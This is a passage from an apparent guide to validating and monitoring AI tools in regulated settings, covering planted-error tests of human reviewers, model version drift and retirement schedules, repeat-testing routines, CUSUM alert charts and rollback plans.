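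The doctors in Chanda's study gave their own answers first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 that were correct. The stronger reason to record a first judgement is that the plant can then see how often staff were right unaided, and how often the tool led them to make or correct an error.

### Validating the review

The organisation can test its reviewers much as it tests the tool, starting with a written description of the task that is more specific than "review the draft". The bank's description might require the investigator to open the account history, compare amounts and dates, and confirm that the narrative gives the reason for suspicion.

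Instructions to reviewers should name the mistakes a model makes, which differ from a colleague's. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager, argues in an opinion piece that traditional reviews miss AI errors because firms designed them to find human ones. He cites a report that EY Canada recalled in May 2026. Its summary valued all loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30% to 50% unused, but later pages gave more than $200 billion for the unused points alone. A reviewer told to compare the summary with the body would have found the contradiction.

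**Planted errors.** The bank then mixes drafts with known errors into the ordinary queue and counts how many the investigators catch. Real failures from the acceptance test, such as the plant's 11 summaries that omitted a duration, are the best ones to use, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. Investigators should know that the bank does this, but not which drafts are planted.

Adding 60 planted drafts to a quarter's 2,500 narratives raises the proportion of bad ones from 3% to about 5%, which few people would notice. Adding the same 60 to 250 narratives would raise it to about 22%, and the investigators would probably look harder than they normally do.

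If the six investigators catch 42 of the 60 bad drafts, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 57% to 80%. For the bank, that means missing between 60 and 130 bad narratives a year. Each investigator reviews only ten of the drafts, which is too few to rank the investigators.

The planted drafts need a safeguard, because an investigator who misses one might send a false report to the Treasury. The system should keep each planted case from being filed and tell the investigator it was planted as soon as they decide. A drug factory should keep invented deviations out of its live records, and can run the exercise in a test environment or on marked copies.

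Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. The bank can also have a second investigator redo a random sample of accepted cases, working from the account history without seeing the draft. If 90 in 10,000 narratives are bad, a sample of 300 should turn up about three.

**Workload limits.** The bank limits how many drafts one person may review in a day, based on how long careful reviewers took in the test, and checks the log against that limit. An operator's description of 300 words takes over a minute to read, so an approval after ten seconds means the reviewer did not read it. Activity in the log is weaker evidence of careful review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish programmers who resolved a defect from those who missed it. The successful programmers spent a larger share of their time not typing,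 presumably because they were reading.

**Records of overrides.** For each output, the log should keep the tool's proposal, the reviewer's first judgement if there was one, the final version, the reason for any change and the time taken. A low override rate, like the low edit rates at NYU Langone, can come from a good tool or from inattentive reviewers, because the rate equals the model's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate, plus the rate of mistaken corrections.

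| Per 10,000 outputs | Wrong outputs | Share caught | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive reviewers | 100 | 90% | 0.9% | 10 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 900 | 10% | 0.9% | 810 |

Planted errors can distinguish the two rows, because attentive reviewers catch them however good the tool is. A high override rate is no better a target than a low one, since the loan officers disagreed too often.

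Showing reviewers what they missed may help them catch more. The programmers caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Some of that gain may have come from practice.

### Whether review replaces validation

Vendors and some users argue that the model does not need validation if a qualified person checks every output. They compare it to a trainee who drafts laboratory reports. The laboratory does not validate the trainee, but has a supervisor read the reports and take responsibility for what goes out. On this view, the tool also produces only drafts, and a person still makes the regulated decision.

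Relying on human review without measuring the model's error rate is reasonable where checking is quick, the reviewer has everything needed to judge, and a missed error does little harm. That would include a tool that drafts meeting invitations and perhaps one that proposes a title for a deviation. It fails elsewhere because the bank cannot calculate how many errors remain without the model's error rate, even if it knows exactly how good its investigators are at catching them. If the model were wrong 20% of the time, the same investigators would let through 600 bad narratives instead of 90.

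The comparison with the supervisor also assumes that the reviewer judges independently. The mammography results suggest otherwise, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The bank also can't measure the model and the investigators separately and multiply the results, because the detection rate depends on which errors this model makes. For example, investigators who catch 95% of wrong dates may rarely notice when a reason for suspicion is missing.

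Testing the plant's classifier and its staff separately can hide how many errors they make together. The tool misses 4 of every 100 critical deviations. Suppose staff catch 2 of those. About a third of the tool's "critical" proposals are false alarms, so staff get used to lowering the class. If they wrongly lower 5% of the 96 deviations that the tool correctly marked "critical", they add almost 5 errors. (Lester's pharmacists accepted between 4% and 8% of the wrong fills that the system had correctly flagged.) Together, the tool and staff then miss about 7 critical deviations in 100, which is fewer than the 10 that staff missed on their own but more than the 4 that the tool misses without them.

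To find out, the plant has to test the reviewer and the model as one process. It already has 500 deviations that experts have classified. One group of staff who have not seen those records classifies half of them with the tool and half without, and a second group does the reverse. The plant then compares each group's final classes with the experts' and applies its acceptance criterion to the combined result. If the figures matched those above, the plant could require a second person to approve any change from "critical" to "not critical" and repeat the test on new cases.

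## Keeping the evidence current after approval

The plant's test results apply to one model version, with one set of standing instructions, on deviations that operators wrote up over five years. They go out of date when any of these changes. The vendor may rewrite the instructions next month, the model developer may withdraw the model next year, and operators will describe new kinds of fault once the plant buys a new machine.

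### How much behaviour changes between versions

The newest measurements come from *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), which changed the model version and kept the prompt the same. Models graded from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and a grade counted as correct if it matched the one a person had given. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the share of correct grades fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. For 28% of passages, the old model's grade was correct and the new one's was wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, this happened for only 2.3% of passages. The paper describes the 28% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but the fall in accuracy is too large for that.

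The same GPT update slightly improved the results with a second prompt, which had the model work through a list of questions. One update can therefore harm one vendor's tool and help another's. Grading search results is not regulated work, but it requires a model to apply a written scale to free text, as the plant's classifier does.

Better models also get some things wrong that their predecessors got right. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six updates of small open-weight models, each of which raised average accuracy. They found no single warning sign, such as low confidence, that predicted the newly wrong answers across tasks and models. Most of the signs they tested depend on the model's internal numbers, which customers of a hosted tool never see, so the plant has to run its own test cases.

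In *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), two pairs of small models answered 2,000 exam questions ten times each. One new version scored 1.6 percentage points higher than the old one, improving in law but getting worse in physics. Its results changed reliably on 21% of the questions, and almost half of those changes were for the worse. Comparing a single run of each version missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli found that three runs per question were enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

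An update can also change the form of an answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which one Claude version wrapped its output in extra data and another wrote code in the wrong programming language. If the plant's tool cannot parse the changed output, it may log a default class, as Khatchadourian's software did.

In the best-known early case, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, as Cacioli recounts.

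### Version pinning and its limit

Version pinning means fixing the exact model version a tool calls, so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind a model ID and gives each new version a new ID. But the software around the model, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word, can change, which occasionally alters the output. Microsoft, which sells access to many developers' models through its cloud, offers a stronger assurance by stating that security patches to its production models don't affect their outputs.

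There is some evidence that pinned versions change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent model update, but a change in the serving software could also explain it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, though this may have been ordinary run-to-run variation. Neither case shows how common such changes are, but both are a reason to rerun some tests even when nobody has announced a change.

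Version names can also mislead. For Claude models before version 4.6, a name without a date was an alias for the newest dated version. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved these aliases within a week of a new release. From version 4.6 on, a name without a date refers to a fixed version. IntuitionLabs reversed these rules in its September 2026 guide to model changes, and a vendor's staff could make the same mistake. Google still offers aliases that move automatically to its latest stable model.

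Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

| | Fixed version | Moving alias | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
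| When the weights change | When the vendor calls a new ID | When the developer moves the name | When the organisation replaces the model |
| What else can change unannounced | Serving software and filters | Serving software and filters | Nothing, if the organisation controls its own machines |
| How long test results can last | Until the developer retires the version | Until the next release, perhaps weeks | As long as the organisation can run the same software and chips |
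| Going back to the old version | Possible until it is retired | Possible only if the old version also has a fixed name | Possible at any time, from a saved copy |

The plant can accept a moving alias for a tool that drafts meeting invitations, but it should insist on a fixed version for the classifier. Evidence lasts longest for a self-hosted model, which few customers can run, but even that evidence goes out of date when the inputs change.

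### Retirement dates and the time a change takes

A fixed model version is available only until the developer retires it. The policies below come from the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page. The Anthropic and OpenAI entries are from late 2026, and the Microsoft and Google entries are from May 2026.

| Company | Notice before retirement | What happens |
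|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests to the old version fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days; it sets the date at launch, normally 18 months ahead | Most deployments move to the replacement automatically unless the customer has turned this off |
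| Google | It announces a date once the next stable version is out | It blocks new access a month before, and requests fail afterwards |

Model providers can give less notice of a retirement than their policies suggest. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice, although its policy is to give six for general models. Vendors can sometimes start planning before a formal notice, because Anthropic lists an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually about a year after release.

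A model's retirement date also depends on where the vendor gets the model. In June 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on its cloud on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. Microsoft also told customers of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, that it would move them from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 after a test period from 30 April to 30 May 2026. Customers could postpone the move once, by 30 days, according to a copy of the notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Anthropic itself kept Sonnet 4.5 available until 30 November.

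Model retirement dates can also move later, though Microsoft grants no extensions. In September, Google extended the life of one image model from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

The model developer emails its retirement notice to the vendor, because the vendor is its customer and the plant is not. Suppose the classifier runs on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave notice on 23 November 2026 and will retire the model on 22 January 2027. If the vendor takes four weeks to adapt its standing instructions to a new model and test them, the plant receives the new version on 21 December and has 32 days, including the holidays. It needs perhaps a week to run its cases and read the differences, two weeks for experts to label new cases, and a week for review and approval. That leaves four days, which is not enough time to run the two versions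 side by side.

Waiting for the vendor's next scheduled release might not be possible either, because Veeva's main releases are about four months apart, twice as long as a 60-day notice.

Microsoft chooses the official replacement for a model only 90 to 120 days before it retires the old one. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved customers on its regional service to GPT-5.1, which had not been available on that service before. A vendor whose customers' data had to stay in one region could not have tested the replacement on that service before the move.

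The plant can save some time by asking the vendor to pass on every model retirement date the day the vendor learns of it, and by labelling test cases all year. If the plant labelled only the cases from a 60-day notice period, it would have about seven critical deviations, far too few for a new test. A device manufacturer can also have the testing method for model changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

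### A routine for repeat testing

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on two sets of cases, a fixed one and a fresh one. The plant's 500 labelled deviations can be the fixed set. Because every version is tested on the same cases, any difference in results comes from the software or from chance. The plant should not share these cases with the vendor, and it should check the labels once a year, since a new procedure can change the right answer.

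The fresh set contains deviations that operators have opened since the last test, labelled by experts in the same way. A plant with 40 critical deviations a year would collect about 20 in six months. Even a perfect score on 20 cases shows only that the miss rate is below 14%, so the fresh set is too small to justify approving a version by itself, but it can still give a warning. A tool with the original 4% miss rate would miss four or more of 20 less than 1% of the time, so four misses would probably mean that the model or the plant's deviations had changed.

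The plant runs each fixed case three times on the old version and three times on the new one. The first run on the new version counts towards the original pass rule (at most 12 misses and 21 false alarms). The other runs help distinguish real changes from random variation.

*RADE* suggests a simple measure, the share of cases on which the two versions choose different outcomes. Suppose the new classifier corrects 5 of the old version's 8 misses and 9 of its 15 false alarms, but adds 6 misses and 4 false alarms. The two versions classify 24 of 500 cases differently, or 4.8%. Total errors fall from 23 to 19, and the new version passes with 9 misses and 10 false alarms.

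The plant then reads all 24 cases. If four of the six new misses involve faults that staff found during cleaning, the new version probably handles such faults poorly, and the plant can have staff classify those deviations unaided until the vendor fixes the problem. The measure compares only outcomes, so it would not reveal a summary that no longer states how long a fault lasted. The summaries need a separate check against the rubric.

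After the tests, the new version should run in shadow mode alongside the old one on live records for a few weeks. In four weeks the plant would open about 30 deviations, three of them critical. That is enough to expose a broken format or a failed lookup, but not to measure an error rate. A bank with 10,000 case narratives a year would get about 770 in the same period and could learn much more.

Bradley argues that how much validation the plant repeats should depend on how much the software's behaviour changed, measured against the original acceptance criteria, and not on the size of the technical change. This is a good reason to run the fixed set early, which takes little work once the labels exist.

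| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes only the help text or the screen colours | Record why no test is needed |
| New model version, standing instructions or search method, same intended use | Partial revalidation with the fixed set, the fresh set and a parallel run |
| New site, product or reporting form | Partial revalidation with new cases from that source, and a fresh look at the acceptance criteria |
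| New function, or less human review | Full revalidation, starting from the intended use |
| A monitoring alert with no known change | Rerun the fixed set at once, then investigate |
| Three months with no announced change | Rerun the fixed set |

### Monitoring between tests

Rerunning the fixed test set can reveal a change in the model but not a change in the inputs, so the organisation also has to check live work. Suppose about 1% of the bank's finished narratives omit the reason for suspicion, a rate the bank has decided to accept. Each week a second investigator redoes 50 randomly chosen narratives, and two or more omissions raise an alert.

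At an error rate of 1%, a weekly sample of 50 has a 60.5% chance of containing no errors (0.99^50) and a 30.6% chance of containing exactly one (50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49). The remaining 9% is the chance of two or more errors, which would trigger an alert, so the bank would investigate four or five false alerts a year. If the error rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alert is about 44% a week, and the first alert would take a little over two weeks on average.

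Requiring three errors instead of two cuts false alerts to about one in 72 weeks, but the bank waits more than five weeks on average to learn that the error rate has tripled. Both rules ignore earlier weeks, which could help show whether two errors in one week are bad luck. One or two every week for a month probably are not.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

new total = old total + errors this week − 1, but never below 0

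Each week, the chart subtracts 1 from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The 1 lies between the 0.5 errors the bank expects each week at a 1% error rate and the 1.5 it expects at 3%. Good weeks lower the total, and a run of slightly bad weeks raises it. If the weekly counts are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the total goes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. A chart with its limit set at 3 raises an alert in the fifth week, but a rule that requires three errors in one week never does.

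| Rule | Average time between false alerts (error rate 1%) | Average time to an alert (error rate 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more errors in a week | 11 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| CUSUM reaches 2 | 47 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| Three or more errors in a week | 72 weeks | 5.3 weeks |
| CUSUM reaches 3 | 183 weeks | 5.7 weeks |

The CUSUM with a limit of 3 takes only a few days longer to detect the problem than the rule requiring three errors, and it raises less than half as many false alerts. The bank could choose the lower limit of 2 if it can accept one false alert a year. With a limit of 3, about 33 bad narratives would go into the files before an alert, compared with 11 in the same period at the usual rate. Checking more narratives each week would shorten the wait.

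The plant opens about eight deviations a week, and fewer than one of them is critical. No chart can quickly detect a change in the miss rate from so few cases. The plant can instead track figures available for every record, such as the share of deviations the tool marks critical at each site. Based on the acceptance test, this share should be about 14% under ordinary conditions. If it drops to 5% over two months, the plant reruns the fixed set and looks for new wording in the operators' descriptions.

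### Going back, and switching off

Before accepting a new version, the plant should write down how it would return to the old one. According to IntuitionLabs, this plan should include the old version's exact identifier, how long it will remain available, what would trigger a return, and who can order one. For a hosted tool, the plant also needs the vendor's agreement to restore the old standing instructions, since the vendor may have rewritten them for the new model. After a return, quality staff have to recheck the records that the new version influenced.

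A rollback plan works only while the old version exists. If the bank's tool also runs on Claude Opus 4.5, and its CUSUM takes 5.7 weeks on average to detect a tripled error rate, the bank would have to switch by about 13 December to have a roughly even chance of detecting the problem before 22 January. That is 20 days after the notice, and the vendor may not have finished adapting the tool by then. A bank that switches in the last week effectively cannot roll back. It can check many more narratives in the first days, or have investigators write the highest-risk ones themselves until it has enough results.

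The last resort is to switch the feature off, though sometimes it stops without the user organisation deciding this. According to Microsoft, if a vendor on its cloud has turned off automatic upgrades and does nothing else, the model stops working on its retirement date. For a regulated function, that may still be safer than an automatic move to an untested model, because staff notice at once when a tool stops.

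The bank can switch off the language model only if its staff can do the work by hand. Suppose an investigator needs 15 minutes to check and finish a drafted narrative and 40 minutes to write one from nothing. With about 190 narratives a week, the bank would need about 80 extra hours of work a week, or two full-time investigators. If it has cut those posts because the tool saved time, a backlog will form, and the 30-day limit for reporting suspicious activity will still apply.

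Staff also need to stay able to do the work without the tool. Someone hired after it arrived may never have written a narrative or classified a deviation unaided. If investigators handle a random share of alerts without a draft, they stay in practice and the bank gets a current measure of how good the manual process is. This also helps the bank check its alert scores. The plant can do the same with its classifications. Once a year, both should switch the feature off for a few days, check that it has stopped running in the background, and see whether the work still gets done on time.
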